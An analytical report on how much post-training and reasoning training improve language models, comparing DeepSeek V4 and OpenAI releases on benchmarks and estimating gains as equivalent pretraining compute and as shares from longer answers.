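| Benchmark (% score) | Flash preview | Flash-0731 | Pro preview | Pro-0813 |
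|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 34.8 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 42.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 45.1 | 51.5 | 48.2 | 60.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 61.8 | 82.7 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| NL2Repo | 39.4 | 54.2 | 38.5 | 61.5 |
| Cybergym | 38.7 | 76.7 | 52.7 | 83.3 |
| DeepSWE | 7.3 | 54.4 | 12.8 | 62.7 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 49.7 | 70.3 | 55.9 | 74.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 15.8 | 25.2 | 16.5 | 25.7 |
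| AutomationBench (public) | 10.8 | 25.1 | 12.8 | 31.8 |
| DSBench-FullStack | 37.0 | 68.7 | 41.8 | 71.1 |
| DSBench-Hard | 25.8 | 59.6 | 31.1 | 67.2 |

With new post-training, Flash gained 21 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 47 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. It moved ahead of the Pro preview on every row, despite having a quarter of the pretraining. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, which depends more on academic knowledge than the agent tasks do, it gained only 3 points and finished level with the Pro preview.

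Artificial Analysis (2026) repeated the comparison with its own tests. On its Intelligence Index, an average over nine evaluations, Flash rose from 40 to 50, while the Pro preview scored 44. The new Flash used about 206 million output tokens to complete the index, 12% fewer than the Flash preview's 234 million, so longer answers cannot explain its higher score. The V4-Flash pair therefore isolates the effect of post-training better than R1 or o1, whose answers grew much longer.

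Flash improved on all nine evaluations, but by very different amounts. On GDPval-AA, which compares models' work on realistic office tasks, its rating rose from 1189 to 1559. Under the standard Elo formula, a lead of 370 points means that the new version should win about 89% of direct comparisons with the old one:

1 / (1 + 10^(−370/400)) ≈ 0.89

Flash's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by 17 points to 79%, and its score on CritPt, a test of physics reasoning, rose by 9 points to 17%. Its GPQA Diamond score rose by only one point to 91%, although it had little room left to improve. On a test of factual knowledge, where it had plenty of room to improve, Flash answered 37% of the questions correctly both before and after the update. It gave fewer wrong answers after the update because it more often declined questions it couldn't answer correctly.

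That unchanged figure also supports DeepSeek's statement about the base. Models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, so a model with substantial new pretraining would probably have answered more of the questions. The larger size of the new release, which NVIDIA lists at 304 billion parameters instead of 284 billion, is consistent with a shared base. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the difference is a small attached module that makes the model faster by drafting several tokens ahead for the main model to check.

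### What the V4-Pro update adds

Flash's lead lasted thirteen days, until DeepSeek also updated V4-Pro. The larger model then led again on every benchmark in the table, by 0.5 to 8.5 points. DeepSeek said that it redid only the post-training for Flash, but it has not said the same about Pro. The two Pro releases likely share a base, since they have the same architecture and number of active parameters.

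If so, the four releases let us compare both levels of pretraining and generations of post-training. On DeepSWE, Pro, with about four times as much pretraining as Flash, scored 5.5 points higher in the previews and 8.3 higher in the updated models. New post-training added 47 points to Flash and 50 to Pro. On Artificial Analysis' index, the Flash preview scored 40 and the Pro preview 44. The updated Flash scored 50, and DigitalOcean's *Now available DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* quotes a score of 53 for the updated Pro. Assuming that this number comes from the same version of the index, the extra pretraining went with a gain of 3 or 4 points, and the new post-training with a gain of 9 or 10.

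Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index are not comparable. Artificial Analysis originally scored the Pro preview at 52, on the version it was using in April, which would make the August update look worth a single point. After a later and larger revision, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* gives the updated model only 23. On the ECI, which avoids this problem, Pro went from 149.2 to 155.2 with the update, and Flash-0731 scored 154.4. About two thirds of each updated model's 90% interval overlaps with the other's, so the ECI puts them in the expected order but cannot clearly separate them, despite the fourfold difference in pretraining compute.

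A simpler explanation for the large gains is that the April models were previews, which DeepSeek may have released before finishing their post-training. In that case, Flash-0731 beat an unfinished version of Pro, and part of the improvement came from work that any developer would have completed before a normal release. This possibility weakens the claim that a new training method caused the gains. The point about prediction still holds, because the two versions of Flash have the same pretraining compute but score 47 points apart on DeepSWE.

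DeepSeek repeated the pattern with V4.1-Flash, which it released on 9 September 2026 and updated on 17 October. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its software, describes the update as new weights with the same architecture, configuration and tokenizer. DeepSeek reported that scores rose from 31.2% to 42.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 36.8% to 42.6% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, with shorter outputs. The guide does not specify which stage of training DeepSeek redid. DeepSeek is unlikely to have repeated pretraining at the same scale within 38 days, but it may have done some continued pretraining.

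### GPT-4o and the models after it

OpenAI's models would be the most important case, because they set the pace for the field after September 2024, but the evidence that they share a base is much weaker. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) state that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. They conclude that post-training alone drove the progress of OpenAI's models for 18 months. If they are right, post-training raised OpenAI's ECI scores from 129 for GPT-4o to 143 for o1, 147 for o3 and 150 for GPT-5.

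Kourabi and Patel do not give a source for the claim, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. They also use it to support their earlier argument that scaling up reinforcement learning is the critical path to better models. Their account of o1 fits Epoch AI's judgement that GPT-4o was probably its predecessor. The claim is harder to accept literally for the whole GPT-5 series, which includes the much cheaper GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. These are presumably smaller networks, so they cannot simply be GPT-4o with different post-training. The claim is probably true of o1, plausibly true of o3 and less certain for GPT-5.

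OpenAI presented GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as the result of scaling up pretraining, and Epoch AI classes it as a non-reasoning model. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, about 8 points above the last version of GPT-4o. o1, which had already been available for two months, scored 142.7, about 13 points above the same version of GPT-4o. The intervals for GPT-4.5 and o1 do not overlap. The three versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released between May and November 2024 lie within 0.6 points of each other, so routine updates without reasoning training had hardly changed the score.

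In this comparison, reasoning training raised OpenAI's scores more than one large step in pretraining did. Which was more efficient is unknown, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's pretraining compute or o1's RL compute. GPT-4.5's 8 points also may not all come from pretraining. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released less than seven weeks later at a small fraction of the price, scored 137.5, so better data and post-training may have been enough to reach the same level with a smaller model.

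GPT-4.5 may also be a poor example of what pretraining can do. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI had pretraining problems that it has since fixed, and that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from scaling up pretraining in the same period. A fairer test of GPT-4.5's larger base would give it the same reasoning training as o1, but OpenAI never released such a model. DeepSeek's four V4 releases come closer to this test, and in them the larger base kept its lead when both models had the newer post-training.

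Cursor, a smaller company that makes a code editor, has said it built its coding model Composer 1.5 by running much more reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model as Composer 1. This statement is clearer than any OpenAI has made about its own models, but outsiders cannot check it because the weights are closed. Kourabi and Patel attribute Cursor's ability to post-train competitive models partly to the data it collects from its users. The Composer models are specialised for programming, so their gains are weak evidence about scores in other fields.

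### Other explanations for the gains

Releases built on the same pretrained model share the same pretraining compute, but developers change many other things between them. For example, the later release may have been trained to imitate the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher, in a process known as distillation. If the teacher had more pretraining, the later release gains some of the benefit of that pretraining, although its own pretraining compute stays the same.

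DeepSeek used distillation in the V4 previews, in a form that mostly avoids this problem. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how the company took the base model and trained a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics, coding or agent tasks, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It then combined the specialists into one model. The combined model wrote its own answers, and at each token the training pushed its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist by reducing a measure of disagreement called the reverse KL divergence:

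Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability the combined model assigns to a possible next token, q is the specialist's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. With only two possible tokens, if the combined model assigned them 80% and 20% while the specialist assigned them 20% and 80%, the divergence would be about 0.83. It falls to zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The divergence provides a signal at every token, while reinforcement learning with a checkable answer provides a single reward for the whole attempt.

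Because the specialists started from the base model, they added no pretraining. It is unknown whether the same is true of V4-Flash-0731. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* notes that DeepSeek did not disclose the new version's training data or how its fine-tuning differed from the preview's. If DeepSeek trained Flash on outputs from V4-Pro, for example, part of Flash's gain would come from a model with four times its pretraining compute, and the comparison would understate the importance of pretraining. Distillation biases the comparison between V3 and R1 in the opposite direction. DeepSeek had already used an early R1-type model to improve V3's reasoning, so the difference between the two releases understates the effect of reasoning training.

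A second difficulty is that the boundary between pretraining and post-training is unclear. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI feeds data from its post-training programmes back into "mid-training", a stage between the two. A company could do this and still truthfully describe the result as the same base model. DeepSeek disclosed that the extra pretraining for V3.1 ran to hundreds of billions of tokens, but for a closed model nobody outside the company would know the amount.

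The harness may also have changed. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) says that DeepSeek tested the new version on public coding tasks at maximum reasoning effort, using its own then-unreleased DeepSeek Harness, but the note does not cover the preview. Artificial Analysis' retest on Terminal-Bench 2.1 implies scores of about 62% for the preview, close to DeepSeek's 61.8%, and 79% for the new version, compared with DeepSeek's 82.7%. About 4 of the 21 points gained may therefore come from DeepSeek's test conditions, which leaves a gain of about 17.

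DeepSWE was not part of that retest, and its result warrants more caution. The preview solved only 7.3% of DeepSWE tasks, although it scored 61.8% on Terminal-Bench. When a capable model scores so low, the cause can be a narrow failure, such as using the tools incorrectly or stopping too early, and fixing it can let the model solve many more tasks. If that happened here, the jump from 7.3% to 54.4% is a real improvement for users but exaggerates how much the underlying ability to write software improved.

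Finally, developers can train models on the kinds of tasks in a benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained most of the advantage of newer base models on two benchmarks, and developers have even more opportunity to do it in post-training. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, which is also the source of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the test sets in the V4 table, DSBench-FullStack and DSBench-Hard, are DeepSeek's own, so nobody else can check how closely the training resembled them.

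Practice on similar tasks probably explains why Flash improved greatly on agent tasks but not in factual accuracy. It is a less convincing explanation for the whole gain, because Flash also improved on independent tests as different as office work, physics problems and questions about long documents. Developers rarely publish an update that failed to raise scores, so the pairs of releases show how much post-training can add to a fixed base when it succeeds, and probably overstate what a typical attempt achieves.

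## Converting the reasoning gain into equivalent pretraining compute

Comparing releases that share a pretrained model gives the reasoning gain in points, but ten points on GPQA Diamond and ten on AIME are different amounts of progress. To put such gains on one scale, researchers estimate how much extra pretraining would have produced them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used this measure to compare prompting, fine-tuning, tool use and other techniques that developers apply after pretraining. Suppose a model with pretraining compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score. Then

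compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score as much as five times the pretraining would have.

Sometimes a pair of existing models provides a lower bound on the gain. Google's Minerva, a version of its PaLM model with extra training on scientific papers, scored higher on the MATH benchmark with 8 billion parameters than PaLM did with 540 billion. The larger model took about 67 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 67. If no such pair exists, the researcher has to fit a curve to models without the technique and estimate C′ from it.

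### The estimate for early reasoning models

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied this measure to reasoning models in August 2025. They wanted to know how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, and worked it out in four steps:

1. They collected the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of one developer's models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-curve to them.
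2. They paired a reasoning model with the model that was probably its base, such as o1 with GPT-4o.
3. They found the point where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and read off the compute.
4. They divided that compute by the base model's pretraining compute.

On GPQA Diamond, o1 at high reasoning effort scored as if it had been pretrained with about nine times as much compute as GPT-4o.

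### How far the answer depends on the slope

If guessing scores 0 and the ceiling is 100%, the S-curve simplifies to

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x is log₁₀ of compute and x₀ is its value at 50% accuracy. The third step solves this for x:

x = x₀ + ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) / k

At 50% accuracy the logarithm is 0, and at 75% it is ln 3, or about 1.10. Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% therefore requires increasing pretraining compute by about 1.10/k powers of ten.

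| Steepness k | Points per tenfold in the middle of the curve | Compute needed to go from 50% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 29 | 9 times |
| 0.8 | 20 | 24 times |
| 0.48 | 12 | About 190 times |
| 0.16 | 4 | About 7 million times |

The last two rows use the earlier GPQA Diamond slopes, Epoch AI's 12 points per tenfold increase in compute and the 4 points from a least-squares line through 14 models. The same 25-point gain is equivalent to 190 times the compute on the first slope and 7 million times on the second. The estimates differ so much because the slope is in the exponent, so halving it squares the compute multiple.

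If GPT-4o lay on the fitted curve, o1's 29-point gain over it and the estimate of nine times the compute imply that the curve rose by about 30 points per tenfold increase in compute. That is two and a half times as steep as the 12-point slope for models from many developers. Scores follow compute more closely within a model family, but the fit doesn't separate the effect of compute from OpenAI's progress in data and methods, which makes the curve too steep and the compute equivalent too small. Ho and Berg acknowledge that ignoring this progress may have led them to underestimate the gain.

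*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives composite capability scores, which allow a similar calculation without relying on a single benchmark. GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 at high effort scores 2.28. Capability rises by k for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so a gain in capability is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by e^(gain/k). The table applies the published values of k to this pair and to two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 (1.97) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking (2.22).

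| Models used for the slope | k | GPT-4o to o1 | Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with known compute | 0.22 | 10 times | 3 times |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 13 times | 3.5 times |
| Llama | 0.18 | 17 times | 4 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 70 times | 8 times |

Fitting all models together gives the steepest slope, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that better algorithms probably bias it upwards. The slopes for single families avoid most of this bias, but each is based on only four models, all from Meta. The paper treats the Llama 3.1 slope as suspect but finds no reason to exclude it. Based on the composite scores, a reasonable estimate is that o1's reasoning gain is equivalent to 10 to 20 times more pretraining compute, though 70 times is possible.

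Comparisons between other kinds of compute have the same weakness. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more RL compute. His evidence includes OpenAI's chart for o1, where AIME accuracy rises about half as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis. It also cites small-scale experiments in which a better RL method more than doubled the slope. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would reduce his estimate from 10,000 times to 100 times.

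### Results by model and benchmark

Ho and Berg compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1 at medium and high effort, and o3 at high effort. They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Across these pairs and three benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME), they estimated that the gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. For the Claude models, they attributed roughly equal shares of the gain to reasoning training and to longer thinking.

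The ranking of benchmarks by gain differs between models. For OpenAI's models, the gain was larger on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, while for the Claude models the reverse was true. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking, the gain in equivalent pretraining compute was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Each curve is fitted to so few models that it is hard to tell how much of this variation reflects the models' strengths and how much comes from errors in the fitted slopes.

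All three benchmarks test mathematics or science, where reasoning models do well. Ho and Berg looked more widely by comparing the average scores of reasoning models and their counterparts on every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection with scores for both members of a pair. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks, and led by more than 5 points on most of the others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 38 benchmarks from the same collection a few months later, so 10% probably means no more than about four.

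Reasoning models gained little on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, or on Lech Mazur's Writing, a test of creative fiction. Ho and Berg suggest that such tasks are harder to check automatically and so harder to train on, and that image understanding may limit progress on GeoBench, though they are not confident in this explanation. However, reasoning models do better on a test of physics from images, and o1 outscored GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for creative open-ended answers, despite GPT-4.5's reputation for writing. Outside benchmarks, where fewer tasks are easy to check, the share of tasks on which reasoning training does not improve performance could be much larger than 10%.

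A technique that does not improve the score normally has an equivalent of 1, and a reasoning model that scores lower than its base has an equivalent below 1. The measure does not work if more pretraining also fails to raise the score. A very large equivalent can reflect a weak effect of compute on that benchmark rather than a large effect of the technique. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a line to PaLM's scores on MATH, they found that Minerva's extra training was equivalent to 1,700 times the compute, and that adding a majority vote over many answers raised this to 1.2 million. On GSM8K, the same combination was equivalent to 6 times the compute. They considered some of these figures implausibly high and concluded that a straight line probably did not describe how the scores grow.

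### Doubts about the pairs and the curve

The estimate covers only two developers because the necessary data was missing for most of the others. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Google had not disclosed enough to estimate Gemini's compute. The remaining model pairs are partly guesses. Ho and Berg say that OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and their Claude estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes this assumption plausible but does not confirm it.

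Alibaba's Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B, released in the same month, are a cleaner comparison. Their ECI scores differ by 5.8 points. At the slopes within Meta's families, 15 and 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap is equivalent to between 2.4 and 14 times the compute. The range is wide even though there is little doubt that the two models are comparable.

The fourth step can also introduce an error, because it divides by GPT-4o's own compute, which OpenAI has not published, instead of the compute at which the curve reaches GPT-4o's score. If GPT-4o already scored as well as the curve predicts for a model with three times its compute, the 9 would include a threefold gain that GPT-4o had before any reasoning training, and reasoning training would account for only the remaining factor of 3. This error would make the estimate too high, whereas a curve that is too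 steep makes it too low, and nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out.

*When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these problems with a controlled experiment. The researchers had one teacher model answer the same questions with its reasoning switched on and off, then trained base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of answers or the other. On mathematics and on general questions with open-ended answers, 3-billion-parameter models trained on the reasoning answers matched or came close to 14-billion-parameter models trained on the direct ones. The benefit was small or inconsistent on general multiple-choice questions.

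If Alibaba pretrained both sizes on the same number of tokens, the larger model used about five times the pretraining compute, so the reasoning gain is equivalent to about a fivefold increase. This is roughly in line with Ho and Berg's figure, which is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment used much smaller models and taught them by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

### Longer answers and unrealistic training runs

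The estimate leaves out the compute used to generate answers, so an equivalent of 10 does not make o1 interchangeable with a GPT-4o that had ten times the pretraining. A larger model would use more compute per token, while a reasoning model writes many more tokens. The estimate also depends on the reasoning model's token budget. Ho and Berg found that versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with larger budgets tended to have larger equivalents.

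People disagree about whether to count the extra thinking as progress. In the comments on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter compared reasoning training to the adoption of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which analysts count as algorithmic progress. The commenter conceded that reasoning may differ because it trades inference compute for training compute, which could make it improper to compare models that give short answers with models that give long ones. The distinction matters less for predicting benchmark scores, since the gain is real either way, but a forecaster who uses the pretraining-compute equivalent also has to assume a token budget.

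Counting the compute used to generate longer answers can reverse the ranking. The revised version of *Scale or Reason?*, the controlled study, reports that reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times as long as direct ones. At equal compute, training a larger model on direct answers was the best choice or close to it in most configurations. Reasoning was competitive only for open-ended tasks and models with at least 7 billion parameters. The training compute in the study's original version, roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP, covers only fine-tuning. Pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model on just one trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. The result therefore applies to someone who can download a larger pretrained model for free, rather than to a developer who has to pay for pretraining.

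At the upper end of the range, the equivalent training run may be impossible. Ho and Berg note that there is not enough text to give a leading model many orders of magnitude more pretraining, and that synthetic data would probably change how scores grow with compute. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If a developer splits extra compute evenly between more parameters and more data, ten times V3's compute requires 47 trillion tokens, close to the 45 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash, and a hundred times requires 148 trillion. A developer could therefore have built the model that a tenfold equivalent describes, but a hundredfold equivalent is closer to a unit for measuring the gain.

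A single figure also assumes that the technique reduces compute by the same factor at every scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes an experiment in which the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design for small training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less for runs 30 times as large. Ho and Berg judged that reasoning training was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer, at least on their benchmarks, but that ranking may depend on the scale at which the two are compared. The gain from reasoning training probably varies with scale too, because reinforcement learning needs a base model that already solves some of the problems.

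Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. They consider the estimates fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks, which is a weaker claim than a general tenfold gain.

### Estimates for 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated the calculation for the leading models of 2026. In February 2026, Epoch AI still put its figure for reasoning training at roughly 10 and said there was too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's index of its work on the subject, lists no newer estimate as of November.

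The original estimate is probably out of date. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed around 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million in December. An estimate based on the first reasoning models is therefore a poor guide to how much later models gain from the same amount of thinking.

High scores also make a new estimate harder. On a curve with k = 1.15, going from 50% to 51% takes 8% more compute, but going from 96% to 97% takes 80% more. At GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, a difference of one or two questions out of 198 could greatly change the equivalent compute.

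DeepSeek's V4 releases allow a rough calculation for 2026, although it measures the gain from newer post-training rather than from reasoning training specifically. V4-Pro had about four times the pretraining compute of V4-Flash, so the scores of the two previews give an estimate of how much each benchmark score rises with pretraining compute. If scores follow an S-curve from 0 to 100%, the update to V4-Flash raised its score as much as multiplying pretraining compute by about 4 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, 25 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 400 on DeepSWE. The method gives no estimate for NL2Repo, because the Pro preview scored slightly below the Flash preview.

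Each slope comes from only two models, and the previews may have been unfinished. The figures also depend on the assumed shape of the curve, and a straight line puts the DeepSWE figure above 100,000. The figure for Humanity's Last Exam is the most reliable because the updated Flash scored almost exactly the same as the Pro preview, so the calculation needs no extrapolation.

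## How much of the gain comes from training and how much from longer answers

A compute-equivalent figure for o1 combines the effects of its extra reinforcement learning and its much longer answers. A developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model, so it matters how much each raised the scores. Estimates of the share due to longer answers range from half to more than 90%, even though they use the same data.

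### OpenAI's two charts

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME with one attempt per problem. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rises in both charts, and the points lie close to a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale.

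OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so readers can't tell how the RL compute compares with pretraining compute or how much compute the longest answers used. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford worked out that each axis covers a factor of about 100, and a later version of the charts with relative numbers confirmed this, but OpenAI hasn't published the absolute amounts. It also didn't say how long the answers were at each point in training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer answers as its training went on, and if o1 did too, the left-hand chart already includes some of the benefit of longer answers.

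Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute-force methods can also produce a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so the right-hand chart alone doesn't show that o1 uses its tokens especially well.

In OpenAI's table of results, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the 2024 AIME by only 4 points, despite using 64 times as many tokens. With a single answer each, o1 scored 65 points higher than GPT-4o. Voting is a crude way to use extra tokens because it can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share, but GPT-4o probably couldn't have matched o1 just by writing more.

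### Ord's exchange rate between training and inference

Ord read the slopes off the two charts. On the right, 100 times more inference compute takes accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. He finds a similar slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a mock AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On the left, 100 times more RL compute takes accuracy only from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold. To gain 60 points at that rate, RL compute would have to grow by

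60 / 16.5 ≈ 3.6 powers of ten, or about 4,300 times

Ord gets 10,000 times by treating the slope as exactly half. If the points lie on an S-curve instead of a straight line, the same readings give about 11,000 times. OpenAI later published a training curve for o1 and o3 on another version of AIME, where accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four powers of ten. A straight line through that data implies about 7,400 times, and an S-curve implies about 4,500. The two charts agree fairly well, though both come from one company and one type of exam.

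If the slope for RL compute is half the slope for inference compute, using ten times more RL compute should raise scores as much as using about 3.2 (√10) times more inference compute. Ord checked this against released models. He puts o3's RL compute at about ten times o1's, and o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. The GPT-5 comparison is weak evidence, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL compute it used for GPT-5, and Ord infers a tenfold increase from the pattern he is testing.

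He also extends the exchange rate to pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggest that 100 times more training compute gives the same gain as about 1,000 times more inference compute. His exchange rate doubles those three powers of ten to six, so matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a million times more RL compute. This estimate combines two rough exchange rates and extrapolates far beyond the data, so it could easily be wrong by several powers of ten.

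The first reasoning models could make large gains despite such poor returns because RL compute started from almost nothing. In Ord's illustration, RL compute equals 1% of pretraining compute for o1 and 10% for o3. Total training compute therefore rises by only 9% from o1 to o3, and o3 needs a third as many tokens.

### Splitting the gain of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The slopes describe what further compute would add. To find out where the existing gain came from, one needs a model before and after reasoning training, with scores at several answer lengths. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, used the Claude pair from Epoch AI's compute-equivalent estimate and made the same assumption that the older model, often nicknamed Claude 3.6, was the base of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then plotted scores against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic axis and divided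 the gain as follows:

1. Draw a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths.
2. Find the line's height at the number of tokens that the older model used.
3. Count the gap between the older model's score and the line as the RL boost, since the answers there are equally long.
4. Count the rest of the rise, along the line to the longest answers, as the gain from inference.

| Benchmark | RL boost (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
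|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest answers on MATH Level 5 had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model already included other improvements, reinforcement learning's share of the gain would be even smaller, because those improvements would account for part of it.

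The second step involves some guesswork because the line has to extend below the shortest answers in the data. Even with extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. The line's shape matters most on Mock AIME, where the older model scored close to zero. Suppose the older model scored 6% and the new one 55% with answers 30 times as long, which matches Ord's total gain of 49 points. A straight line puts the new model at 10% when its answers are as short as the older model's, so the RL boost is 4 points. An S-curve that rises from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in tokens flattens near the bottom and puts it at 14%, which doubles the boost to 8 points. Ord also tried S-curves and found that the RL boost still accounted for much less of the gain than longer answers did.

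### Why Epoch AI found an even split

To get their even split between training and longer thinking, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI credited training with the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned off. They credited inference with the further improvement from turning thinking on.

With thinking off, the model doesn't write a separate chain of thought, but it still reasons in its answer, which is longer than the older model's. Ord credits the gain from this extra length to inference, while Ho and Berg credit it to training. On MATH Level 5, Ord's line rises by about 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so using two to three times as many tokens adds 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as training gains raises training's share of the total gain from 18% to between 35% and 44%.

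The unit of measurement accounts for more of the difference. Ord counts percentage points, while Ho and Berg count multiples of pretraining compute, which correspond to distance along an S-curve. Near the bottom of the curve, a gain of a few points corresponds to a large distance. In the Mock AIME example, the RL boost of 8 points is 16% of the gain in points but 31% of the distance along the curve. Adding the effect of two to three times as many tokens raises training's share to about half. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither unit is correct for every purpose.

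The thinking-off comparison shows that reasoning training improves a model even when it can't use a long chain of thought. *DeepSeek-V4*'s successor releases support this, since V4-Flash-0731 scored higher than its preview with fewer tokens. But answering with thinking off differs from the old way of answering. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models both in their normal mode and when made to skip the separate thinking stage. With about 700 tokens on AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy was 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. With around 3,500 tokens and a single attempt, the thinking mode scored higher. A single reasoning model can thus have two curves of score against tokens, and the estimated RL boost depends on which one the analyst extends back to short answers.

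### Why no split is unique

When the effects of training and longer answers interact, the share of the gain credited to each depends on which one an analyst counts first. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) show how much this order can matter. They took Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that already reasons at length, and trained it further on mathematics with reinforcement learning. During training they cut off each answer at about 8,000 tokens and gave no reward to unfinished ones. They tested the model before and after this training on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, using different token budgets.

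| AIME accuracy | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| After the extra training | 50.4% | 56.5% |

Training and the larger budget together raise accuracy by 47.3 points, from the top left of the table to the bottom right. If we count training first, it adds 41.2 points and the larger budget adds 6.1. If we count the larger budget first, it adds 69.6 points and training subtracts 22.3. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the effect of training depends on the budget, which statisticians call an interaction.

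Much of the gain at 8,000 tokens came from finishing in time, since 95% of the original model's answers hit that limit. On GPQA Diamond with a 4,000-token budget, interrupting the original model and making it answer raised accuracy by 56 points. A large gain from RL at a short length may therefore mean that the model has learned to stop in time, which is useful, rather than to reason better.

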